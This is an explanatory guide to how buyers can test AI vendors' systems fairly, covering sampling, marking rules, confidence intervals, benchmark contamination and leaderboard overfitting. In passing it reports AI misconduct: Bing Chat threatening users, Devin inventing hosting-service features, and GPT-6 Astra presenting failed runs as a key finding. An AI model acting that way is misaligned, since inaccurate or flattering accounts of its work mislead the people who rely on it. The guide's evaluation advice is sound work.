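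Twenty-one of the 39 forms had no performance results, even though the form calls for them. Eighteen of those listed a metric, such as the word error rate of a transcription system, but no number. Other forms included a number that a reader could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used publicly available test data, so agencies could not repeat them or use them to compare vendors.

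The researchers also scored the forms from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 got full marks. They did worst on training data and evaluation, where 22 got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

Vendors gave several reasons for leaving information out. Anything they write to a government agency may become public under records laws and go, as one put it, "right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many build on another company's model and can't see its training data. Some also treated the form as advertising, understandably, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry.

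These reasons are more convincing for some omissions than for others. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know what went into it, but it can still count how often its own product answers a permit question correctly. Publishing that count would not reveal its prompts or code. A poor result might well help a competitor's sales staff, but a buyer should infer a weak product from silence kept for that reason.

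But leaving out the number doesn't mean that all 21 vendors have bad products. Some may never have run a proper test, as in Dye's model, and none had much reason to expect a penalty for it. The coalition's review mainly checks whether a form is complete, so a vendor may pass just by naming a metric.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should not judge quality from the forms alone, and that the coalition should not base its planned quality certification on them alone. They still see the forms as a useful way to start a conversation. If a vendor says it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process," for example, the agency can ask what the reviewers do. One agency employee said a vendor had answered frankly, if imperfectly, because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha.'"

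That is a fair argument for the first meeting, but an agency that must eventually choose between vendors needs comparable answers. It can have both by telling vendors that early answers won't count against them, then sending a second, shorter request that it will score.

### How to score a blank

The scored request should ask every vendor for the same results in the same format. A city buying a system to answer questions about building permits might ask for the following:

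- the number of permit questions in the vendor's most recent test, where they came from, and how many the system answered correctly on the first run
- the attempt count, and the scores of the versions the vendor did not choose
- the share of answers that a person corrected or approved
- the version tested, and whether it is the one on sale
- the worst failures the vendor knows of, and what it changed afterwards

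Vendors are especially unlikely to volunteer the last item. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023.

The buyer should also state in the request that a blank will get a fixed score, set lower than the buyer expects from any product on sale. Giving a blank the lowest score that any other vendor reports would fail with the four vendors above, because the 43% vendor would stay silent and receive the 50% vendor's score. If a blank scores 40%, even the 43% vendor does better by answering, as long as answering is only a small burden. The buyer can reduce that burden by accepting test logs the vendor already has and by agreeing to confidentiality where the law allows it.

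A low fixed score for missing test results is harsh on a new company with a good product. The buyer can solve this by offering to run a short test itself, on the same terms for every vendor. This gives vendors a quick way to get a result, so any that refuse can no longer say they had no chance to get one.

| Vendor's reply | How to score it |
|---|---|
| "312 of 400 correct on the first run; we tried one version" | 78%, subject to a spot check |
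| "90% accuracy in internal testing" | As a blank, until the vendor supplies the number of questions and the attempt count |
| "We track word error rate" | As a blank |
| "We haven't tested that" | As a blank, with the offer of a test |
| "That's confidential" | As a blank, with the offer of a confidentiality agreement if the law allows one |

Every item a vendor leaves blank gets the same score because the buyer can't tell which excuses are true. If "not tested" scored better than "confidential", vendors with bad results would say they hadn't run the test.

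Scoring blanks severely gives vendors a reason to make up numbers or leave failed versions out of the attempt count. The buyer can ask for the log behind each figure and rerun a few cases, which should expose most invented results. Hidden attempts are much harder to catch, and Farina and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a direct ban on selecting evidence. Vendors' own figures are therefore more useful for choosing which systems to test than which one to buy.

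## Choosing the test tasks yourself

Vendors' own figures can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the best system on the vendors' tasks may not be the best on the buyer's. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A pre-release version solved 3% of FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems that no one had yet solved. Rankings also change with the tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of many benchmarks, but three points behind on software engineering.

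A buyer can choose test tasks from its own work, without suggestions from any vendor.

### Drawing the tasks

Suppose a housing association gets 12,000 written repair requests a year and wants an AI agent to read each one, decide how urgent it is and book the right trade. The association should first define the population, meaning all the tasks the agent would have to handle. Here that is every written request from the past 12 months, since a shorter period might miss the winter's broken boilers. The list should come from the inbox rather than the archive of completed repairs, because the archive leaves out duplicates, vague messages and requests meant for another landlord, which the agent will also receive.

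The association can then number the requests and have a spreadsheet pick some at random, since staff who pick by hand may choose tidy or memorable cases. A request should stay in the sample even if it seems unfair. If a request is unusable, perhaps because someone has deleted the photo, the association replaces it with the next one picked at random and reports how many it replaced.

A buyer with no past records can collect every request that arrives over the next few weeks. No vendor can have seen these requests before.

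Rare but serious cases should be sampled separately. If 240 of the 12,000 requests are emergencies, such as gas leaks, a random sample of 150 would include only about three. The association should instead draw 150 ordinary requests and 50 emergencies. Suppose the agent handles 138 of the ordinary requests correctly (92%) and 40 of the emergencies (80%). Pooling the two groups gives 178 out of 200, or 89%, which is too low because emergencies make up a quarter of the sample but only 2% of all requests. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all requests gives 0.98 × 92% + 0.02 × 80%, or 91.8%.

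Even the correct average is a poor guide to cost. If a mistake on an ordinary request wastes a $40 visit and a mishandled emergency costs $2,000 on average, this agent's mistakes would cost about $38,000 a year on ordinary requests and $96,000 on emergencies. An agent that did slightly worse on ordinary requests, such as dripping taps, and better on emergencies, such as gas leaks, could easily be the better buy.

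### Setting the conditions and the marking rule

Before any system runs, the association should write down the version each vendor is entering, a test setup that matches what the contract will cover, and limits on time and money for each request. The cost of the current method is a natural spending limit. If a clerk paid $30 an hour takes ten minutes to handle a request, the agent can spend up to $5 on it.

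The marking rule defines success, so a stricter rule can greatly change the result. Fortune (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which AI models from late 2025 did minimally sufficient work on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of doing superior work never passed 50%, whatever the length of the task.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong tested newer models in November 2026 for a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard.

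A buyer who hopes to save labour should grade each task as a whole, pass or fail. The work passes if the person who normally approves such work would approve it unchanged. Partial credit is useful only if the buyer plans to have staff finish the work, in which case the buyer should time how long they take to finish it.

A single accuracy figure can mislead when the system sorts cases. An agent that never called anything an emergency would be right about urgency 98% of the time but miss every real emergency. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises public buyers to look at precision and recall as well. Recall is the share of real emergencies that the agent flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are real emergencies. If the agent flags 320 requests a year, including 192 of the 240 real emergencies, its recall is 192/240, or 80%, and its precision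 is 192/320, or 60%.

The buyer should also test its current method, because staff make mistakes too. An agent that gets 92% of requests right is an improvement on clerks who get 88% right. The clerks have to redo the sampled requests without seeing the old files. If the answer key were the clerks' decisions from last year, those decisions would score 100%, and the agent would lose a mark every time it corrected a mistake in them. A better key uses what the plumber or electrician found on arrival.

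### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a system succeeds on 80 of 100 randomly drawn tasks. Its true success rate is probably not exactly 80%, so the buyer needs a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many tests, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the result:

|0.80 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100).

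If the true rate were 71.1%, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the result would be 8.9 points away, just at the limit. If it were 86.7%, the standard error would be 3.4 points and the result would be 6.7 points away, again at the limit. The interval is therefore about 71% to 87%.

| Tasks | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
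| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

The right number of tasks depends on the success rate above which the system would pay for itself. If that rate is 60%, 40 successes in 50 are enough to go ahead. If it is 75%, even 80 in 100 leaves real doubt, and the buyer might need 400 tasks. The total number of requests hardly matters, so 100 tasks are about as informative for a firm with a million requests a year as for one with 12,000.

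These intervals account only for chance and assume that the tasks are independent. Ten emails about the same burst pipe are effectively one task, so the association should keep only one of them.

#### Why every vendor should get the same tasks

A buyer comparing two vendors needs fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones. If each vendor gets a separate set, one may get more of the hard tasks by chance. A shared set prevents this, and only the tasks on which exactly one vendor succeeds then help the buyer tell them apart.

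Suppose vendor A would succeed on 85% of tasks and vendor B on 75%. With separate sets of *n* tasks each, the variance of the measured gap is

[0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25]/*n* = 0.315/*n*.

Now suppose they share the tasks, A alone succeeds on 14% of them and B alone on 4%. The gap is still 10 points, but its variance is

[0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10²]/*n* = 0.17/*n*.

For an 80% chance of a statistically clear result, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. With a separate task set for each vendor, that takes 2.8² × 0.315/0.10², or about 247 tasks per vendor, so the buyer has to prepare about 494 answers. Using the same tasks for both vendors reduces the total to about 133.

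The saving depends on how correlated the vendors' results are. If A's successes were independent of B's, their results would differ on 32.5% of tasks, and the variance would again be 0.315/*n*. Sharing tasks would then halve the number of answers to prepare but not the number of runs.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents the same 50 unpublished physics research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems, including all 46 that Claude Opus 5.5 solved. If two equally good agents differed on three problems, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time, so Astra's lead may be luck. Luck doesn't explain its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 34. Those two differed on 15 problems, all in Astra's favour, and equally good agents would produce such a one-sided split only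 about once in 16,000 times.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Around the start of 2025, Answer.AI staff spent a month testing the AI agent Devin on tasks they chose from their own work. The first two tasks went well. In one, Devin moved data from a note-taking application into a spreadsheet and guided its user through the necessary permissions. But only one of the other 18 tasks succeeded, while 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Staff could not predict which tasks would work, even when similar ones had succeeded.

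Three successes in 20 give a 95% interval of about 5% to 36% for the success rate, but this is only a rough guide because Answer.AI's staff picked tasks they wanted done instead of drawing them at random. They also judged success informally. They counted research for a chat bot as a success even though some of its sample code was wrong, because they wanted only the general idea. Another task was impossible, but Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features of the hosting service. Answer.AI called that result inconclusive. A marking rule written beforehand could have defined the right response to an impossible request as reporting that it can't be done.

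The trial included a comparison with the current method. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

Agents have improved since then, both in programming and outside it. By February 2026, the leaders had reached 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, far above Devin's 13.86% on the original SWE-bench in 2024. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's, using what The Decoder describes as 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The best agent's rate rose from 2.5% to about 16% in eight months.

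Answer.AI's method is still much more useful than its result. A firm that repeated the trial today, choosing tasks at random and marking the results by a written rule, would learn how well a current system does the firm's own tasks, which it can't learn from the old trial or the new benchmarks.

### Mathematics problems fixed in advance

Mathematicians have built stricter tests of the same kind. In the First Proof project, researchers contributed problems from their own work that they had solved but never published. A buyer's past cases have the same advantage, since their answers are known but not public. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof's second round, in which the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees for each.

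The four systems together earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems, so a buyer choosing one of them should expect fewer. Expert referees can judge things an automatic check can't, such as whether a proof cites earlier work correctly, but the organizers have to recruit them again for each new system.

FrontierMath Erdős uses an automatic check instead. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model succeeded only if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none.

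Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931 that may have been the oldest open problem Erdős posed, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it exceeded their cost limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used an older model's rates, which were about half as high. At the real prices, the disproof cost $405. A buyer who sets a cost limit should check current prices before a test.

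The budget strongly affects the score. In further attempts, many with more money, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of the five in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 each. If it had worked the same way under a $100 limit, only two of those six attempts would have succeeded.

Other people then joined in, and 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, many of them from OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's website for the benchmark. The share of the same list solved is therefore 3% for one model with one cheap attempt, 7% for that model with more attempts and money, and 25% for anyone using any method.

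#### Why 3% is compatible with the famous proofs

The low score came during a run of major results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had solved ten long-open problems. An AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, followed in September, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls frontier systems "superhuman" at solving open problems.

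Both are true. The famous proofs show that AI can solve such problems, while the 3% is the success rate of one model working alone on a fixed list, at a cost of $300 a problem. A mathematics department deciding whether to subscribe would want the success rate, but the proofs matter more to someone wondering whether AI could prove a famous conjecture.

Bloom deliberately chose hard problems, so the 3% also shouldn't be taken as the success rate on ordinary open problems. At $300 an attempt, each solution costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be modest for an important problem.

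### What goes wrong

#### Unrepresentative tasks

A list of the hardest cases is useful for tracking progress, but it poorly predicts how a system will perform over a year's work. It may also fail to show which vendor's system is better. For example, four of the five models tested on FrontierMath Erdős scored zero.

Removing the easy cases has a similar effect. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to follow future models, but the remaining tasks understate what AI can already do for Epoch. A buyer should keep easy tasks in the sample in proportion to how often they come up, because the savings may come from them.

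#### Marking that favours polish

Work can look finished when it isn't. In Epoch's test, Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A marker who read only the write-up might well have passed the work. Devin once gave Answer.AI a web page with good-looking buttons, but the new theme did nothing, which someone discovered only by trying to change the colours.

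The housing association can guard against this by listing, for each request, the facts a marker must check, such as whether the agent booked an electrician and for which day. Someone else should put all the results into one format, remove the vendors' names and mix in the clerks' work. Two people should mark some of the same requests separately. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague, and the association should fix it before the real test.

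#### Wrong answer keys

Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more of their physics problems wrong. When consulted again, the experts who had contributed those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers all matched the corrected solutions. The researchers also found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and changed the marking to accept each convention the agents had chosen.

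Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and a system is right 98% of the time. It will match the key on about 93% of tasks, and roughly seven in ten of its apparent failures will be correct answers marked wrong because the buyer's staff made mistakes in the key. A buyer who counts all those failures against the system will underestimate it.

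Automatic checking still needs a careful person. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but as SiliconANGLE points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

If the buyer rechecks the answer key only where its favourite vendor's system failed, the corrections will favour that vendor. The buyer should recheck the key wherever any system disagrees with it, without knowing which system that was, and then mark all the systems again. The best tasks to start with are those where two systems gave the same answer and the key gave a different one.

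### When a vendor says the buyer used its product badly

A vendor whose system does poorly may reply that the buyer chose the wrong settings or wrote poor instructions, and sometimes this is fair. On one physics problem, Opus repeatedly hit its output limit and produced no valid answer when it had web access, but it solved the problem without it. Chandra and colleagues also ran two freely available models inside other companies' agent software, and they acknowledge that other pairings might do better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the latest gains on the Remote Labor Index came from newer models with stronger scaffolding (the software around the model). Those scores don't show how much the scaffolding contributed.

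In other cases the setup makes little difference. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and other agents to help it, although neither addition had improved accuracy in an earlier test on similar conjectures. A buyer can't know beforehand whether the setup will make much difference.

The simplest answer is to let each vendor set up its own product for a fixed period, using practice cases that will not count. The association might draw 40 more ordinary requests and ten more emergencies in the same random way, and give them to every vendor with the answers and the marking rule. Each vendor would then have ten working days to adjust its settings and ask questions, and every vendor would see all the replies. The vendors' questions may expose errors in the marking rule in time to correct them. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends trial access for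 repeated testing when a public body is buying something new.

When the period ends, each vendor hands over the final version of its system, a list of what it changed and the number of hours it spent. The association runs that version on the real test tasks without adjustments. It should also decide beforehand what happens if its own equipment fails. If a run stops because the association's network went down, it should be repeated, but a run that exceeds the agreed time limit counts as a failure.

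The association should count the cost of setup hours as part of the system's price. If a vendor needed three engineers for the full ten days, the association should ask who will do that work after the sale and whenever the booking system changes. A vendor that says ten days was too short may be right, but its bid should then include the longer setup period and its cost.

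## Keeping the test cases hidden from the vendor

The housing association's test will be fair only if it uses held-out cases, which are requests the vendors have not seen and could not have tuned their systems on. Even these cases can become unreliable over time, because they may leak into a system's training data, which is called contamination, or a vendor may see its score often enough to tune the system to the test without seeing the answers.

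### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

Contamination has already spoiled one of the best-known AI tests, SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a project's code from before a known issue was fixed. The model writes a fix, and the project's own tests, which the model doesn't see, check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and AI companies soon quoted their scores in launch announcements.

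In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

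This is good evidence that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. A system that would solve 70% of the tasks without having memorized any answers, but has memorized the answers to a fifth of them, will score roughly 76% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%).

OpenAI also found serious errors in the marking. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of these tasks were flawed. In one, the tests rejected any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never gave. These flawed tasks make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models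 had already reached 80.9%.

The tests were also sometimes too lenient. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes that had passed, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but it also stopped being useful. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

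Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". When it runs the test, it cuts off internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, because a model could otherwise look up the answer. A buyer who tests on past cases should likewise hide any records of how each case was resolved. If an agent can open the association's booking system and see that an electrician visited the flat in March, it doesn't need to work out which trade to send.

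### Tuning to a test without seeing the answers

Even if the cases stay private, a vendor that can submit repeatedly may learn the answers from its scores alone. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a repair request is urgent, and the vendor's system is worthless. The vendor submits 200 lists of coin-toss answers and learns only how many answers on each list were right. About 92 of the lists will score above 50, and those will average about 54.

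The vendor then takes a majority vote of those 92 lists on every question. Each list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any question, so the vote is right much more often than a single list. The final list should get about 80 of the 100 questions right, although the vendor has learned nothing about repairs.

| Lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the lists above 50 | Expected score on new questions |
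|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59 | 60 | 50 |
| 50 | 61 | 66 | 50 |
| 200 | 64 | 80 | 50 |

With 20 lists, the vote scores barely higher than best-of-N selection, but with 200 it scores 16 points higher. A longer test helps, because with 1,000 questions the vote of 200 lists would get only about 60% right.

The example is a small version of an attack that Blum and Hardt tried in *The Ladder* (2015) on a simulated contest with 4,000 hidden answers. They scored it the way Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, does. The public score improved greatly, but the final list did no better than coin tosses on 8,000 other answers.

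A vendor that keeps changing its instructions, resubmitting and keeping whatever raises the score gets a milder version of the effect seen with coin tosses, perhaps without realizing it. The effect is often small. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality and found little overfitting. They suggest that people don't overfit much when they use the hidden answers only to check whether a new version clearly beats their last one.

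### Limiting what each score reveals

Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder method, the organizer records the vendor's best score so far and announces a new score only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old score, so the vendor can't tell whether its new version was slightly better or much worse.

In one version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Suppose that on a 400-case test, the new submission gets 12 cases right that the old one got wrong, and 8 wrong that the old one got right. Its score is 1 percentage point higher, but the standard error is √20/400, or 1.1 points, so the vendor sees its old score again. If it had gained 16 cases and lost 4, the standard error would have been the same but the score would have been 3 points higher, and the vendor would have seen the new score.

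A vendor can then submit as often as it likes, because the possible error in the announced score grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, vendors don't learn about small but real improvements, and the guarantee is weak for short tests. For 400 cases and ten submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the announced score is within about 40 points of the true score. If the vendor had finalized all ten versions before the test, a standard formula would give about 9 points. The Ladder did far better than its guarantee in the simulated attack, but a buyer with a few hundred cases should simply allow fewer submissions.

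A vendor can also get around the Ladder by entering under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A buyer should therefore treat a vendor and its resellers as one entrant if they offer the same system.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The vendor gets a practice set to use freely, but can check its results against the hidden set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm compares the scores on the two sets, with some random noise added to the comparison. If the scores are close, it returns the practice score, which reveals very little about the hidden cases. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden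 score plus a small random error. A vendor that scored 82% in practice and 80% on the hidden cases would probably be told 82%. If it had scored 92% in practice and the same 80% on the hidden cases, it might be told 78% or 81%, and would know that it had tuned too closely to the practice set.

These answers stay close to the truth even if the vendor uses each one to plan its next version, until too many of them have revealed a gap between the two sets. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives a limit that grows with the square of the number of hidden cases, so doubling the hidden set allows about four times as many such answers. But on a small hidden set, the added error may be too large for the answers to be useful.

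Simpler rules suit most buyers better. Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack still works if the rounding unit is no larger than 1/√*n* for *n* cases, which is 5 points for 400 cases. Retiring cases after use is safer. A buyer with 600 cases could split them into three sets of 200 and test each new version on a fresh set. The vendor could then learn nothing about the remaining cases from earlier scores, but at an 80% success rate the standard error of each score would rise from 1.6 points to 2.8.

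### Why a secret test can encourage broad improvement

Hiding the cases can also change what a vendor works on before the test. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer decides what to improve, and then the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator and developer each know of some tasks that matter to the public, but perhaps neither knows of them all.

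If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the vendor does best by working only on that list. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a secret list, the vendor does best by improving at everything it thinks might be on the list, which may include tasks the evaluator never thought of. For example, the housing association may have forgotten to include requests written in Polish, but a vendor that hasn't seen the test may prepare for them just in case.

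The benefit of hiding the test cases depends on what the vendor expects them to cover. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the vendor's model can fall short of the best one for the public, and this limit is lower the more closely the vendor's expectations match what the public needs. If a vendor correctly guesses that the association tests only in English, hiding the test cases gives it no reason to work on Polish.

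Random testing makes the ranking of vendors unstable. At an 80% success rate, the standard error is 40 percentage points with one pass-or-fail task, 13 with ten and 4 with 100, so vendors may change places between rounds even if their systems haven't changed. Using more tasks makes the ranking more stable, but if developers see those tasks afterwards, they learn what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The more tasks the evaluator revealed in each round, the faster the developer's effort drifted away from what mattered. The drift later shrank if the evaluator kept adding tasks from areas it had neglected. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the test.

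They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. With 400 possible tasks, an 80% success rate and a test that the evaluator corrects by a tenth each round, the formula gives about three tasks. A buyer making a single purchase should use far more, because it needs an accurate score now and has little reason to care how vendors train for later rounds.

### How NIST tests face recognition

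The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition software on images the vendors don't see. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* already used "sequestered data". The program now has two parts, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) for checking identity and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) for analysing images.

Vendors send their software to NIST, which runs it. For the video test, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* requires developers to sign an agreement, adapt their software to a published interface and encrypt the copy they send. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide.

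NIST first checks that the software gives the same output on its computers as on the developer's. The images for this check aren't necessarily like those in the test, and NIST says they aren't suitable for training. NIST then times the software, runs the full evaluation and publishes a report. It says a developer may submit to the main tests only once every four months, so the developer gets at most about three scores a year to learn from.

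The tests are still running after NIST put them on hold in August 2025 for a system upgrade (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). In September 2026, results for one-to-one matching, which checks whether two images show the same person, showed new leaders and persistent differences between demographic groups (Singal (2026), *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). In October, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that new entrants to the one-to-many test, which searches for a face in a large collection, must now first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching.

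Vendors accept these conditions partly because many customers expect a NIST result, and some contracts require one, as Biometric Update notes. A single buyer has less influence, and the companies behind the leading language models rarely give customers a copy of the model. But a buyer can use NIST's method with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

### When the vendor runs the model

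With most commercial AI systems, the buyer has to send every test case to the vendor's servers, so the association should agree on written terms before it sends anything. The vendor should promise not to train or tune on the test requests or the system's answers. It should also promise to delete its logs after a fixed period, such as 30 days, and to let staff read them only to deal with a fault the association has reported. The same terms should bind any other company whose model the product uses.

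The association can't easily check whether a vendor keeps these promises, so the test should leave a vendor little to gain by breaking them. The association should draw the final cases from requests that arrive after each vendor has handed over its final version, so no system can have trained on them. At 12,000 requests a year, 150 ordinary requests would arrive within a week, but 50 emergencies would take about 11 weeks to arrive. If the association can't wait that long, it can use older emergencies that have never left its own systems.

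The association should use the final set only once. It should run all the cases in one session, keep the answer key on its own computers and tell no vendor its score until every vendor has finished. If a vendor fixes a problem and asks for another try, the association needs new cases. It can also send the cases through an ordinary customer account, mixed with everyday requests, to make the test harder for the vendor's staff or the model to recognize.

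Cases can also leak through the buyer's own consultants or website. OpenAI recommends that anyone who posts test material protect it with a password and include a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that marks a document as test material. AI developers can then filter the document out of their training data, but only if they look for the string.

### Letting vendors contest a secret test

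Vendors can reasonably object that they have no way to challenge a test they can't see. Anyone could inspect the tests in SWE-bench Verified, yet 18 months passed before OpenAI published its audit. If those tests had been secret, a developer whose solution failed because it lacked the name `get_annotation` would never have found out why. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can be harder to audit.

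Vendors' own secret tests are worse, because only the vendor knows the cases. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but didn't disclose what the test contained. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both public and internal tests. The trail would include any audit results, any requirements the tests assume but the tasks don't state, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test.

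A buyer can largely assure vendors that the test is fair without revealing the hidden cases to them. Practice cases show vendors what the questions and marking look like. An independent auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can check a random sample of the hidden cases before the test. The buyer can also give every vendor a cryptographic hash of the test file beforehand, which is a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed a case later.

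After all the systems have run, but before it decides, the association can show each vendor the cases its system failed and allow a week for objections. If an objection exposes an error in the answer key, the association needs to mark every system again. Once it has signed the contract, it can remove tenants' names and addresses and release the whole set, but it will then need new cases for its next purchase.

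## Repeating the test and tying payment to results

Even a well-hidden test gives the housing association only one result, which may not hold up. Repeating the test can rule out different explanations for a good score, depending on what changes. If the association runs the same requests again and the score barely changes, luck in the first runs is an unlikely explanation. If a different tester gets the same score, hidden help or an unusually favourable setup becomes unlikely too. If the system also does well for another landlord with different tenants, its success probably isn't limited to the first association.

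If a vendor says it has repeated its demonstration a hundred times, that only addresses the possibility that the first success was luck. An employee who quietly tidied the inputs for the first run could have done the same for the other 99.

### Consistency across runs

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding on all of eight runs. A tenant who sends it eight repair requests would therefore have a 57% chance of encountering at least one mistake.

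That calculation assumes the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every request. An agent could also average 90% by always handling the same 90 requests in 100 correctly and always getting the other ten wrong.

| | Failures scattered | Failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Requests right in both of two runs | 81% | 90% |
| Requests right in all of eight runs | 43% | 90% |
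| Requests with one success and one failure in two runs | 18% | 0% |

Concentrated failures are easier to manage than scattered ones, which require a clerk to check everything. If the ten requests have something in common, such as a photo the agent can't read, the association can send requests of that kind to a clerk.

Running each request twice is enough to distinguish scattered failures from concentrated ones. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a given request, the share of requests it gets right both times is the average of *p*², which equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of *p* between requests. Suppose the agent averages 92% and gets 89% of requests right both times. That share would be 85% if failures were fully scattered and 92% if they were fully concentrated, so this agent is a little over halfway from scattered to concentrated. To estimate the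 average more precisely, though, the association should add new requests instead of more runs, because rerunning a request that always fails adds no information.

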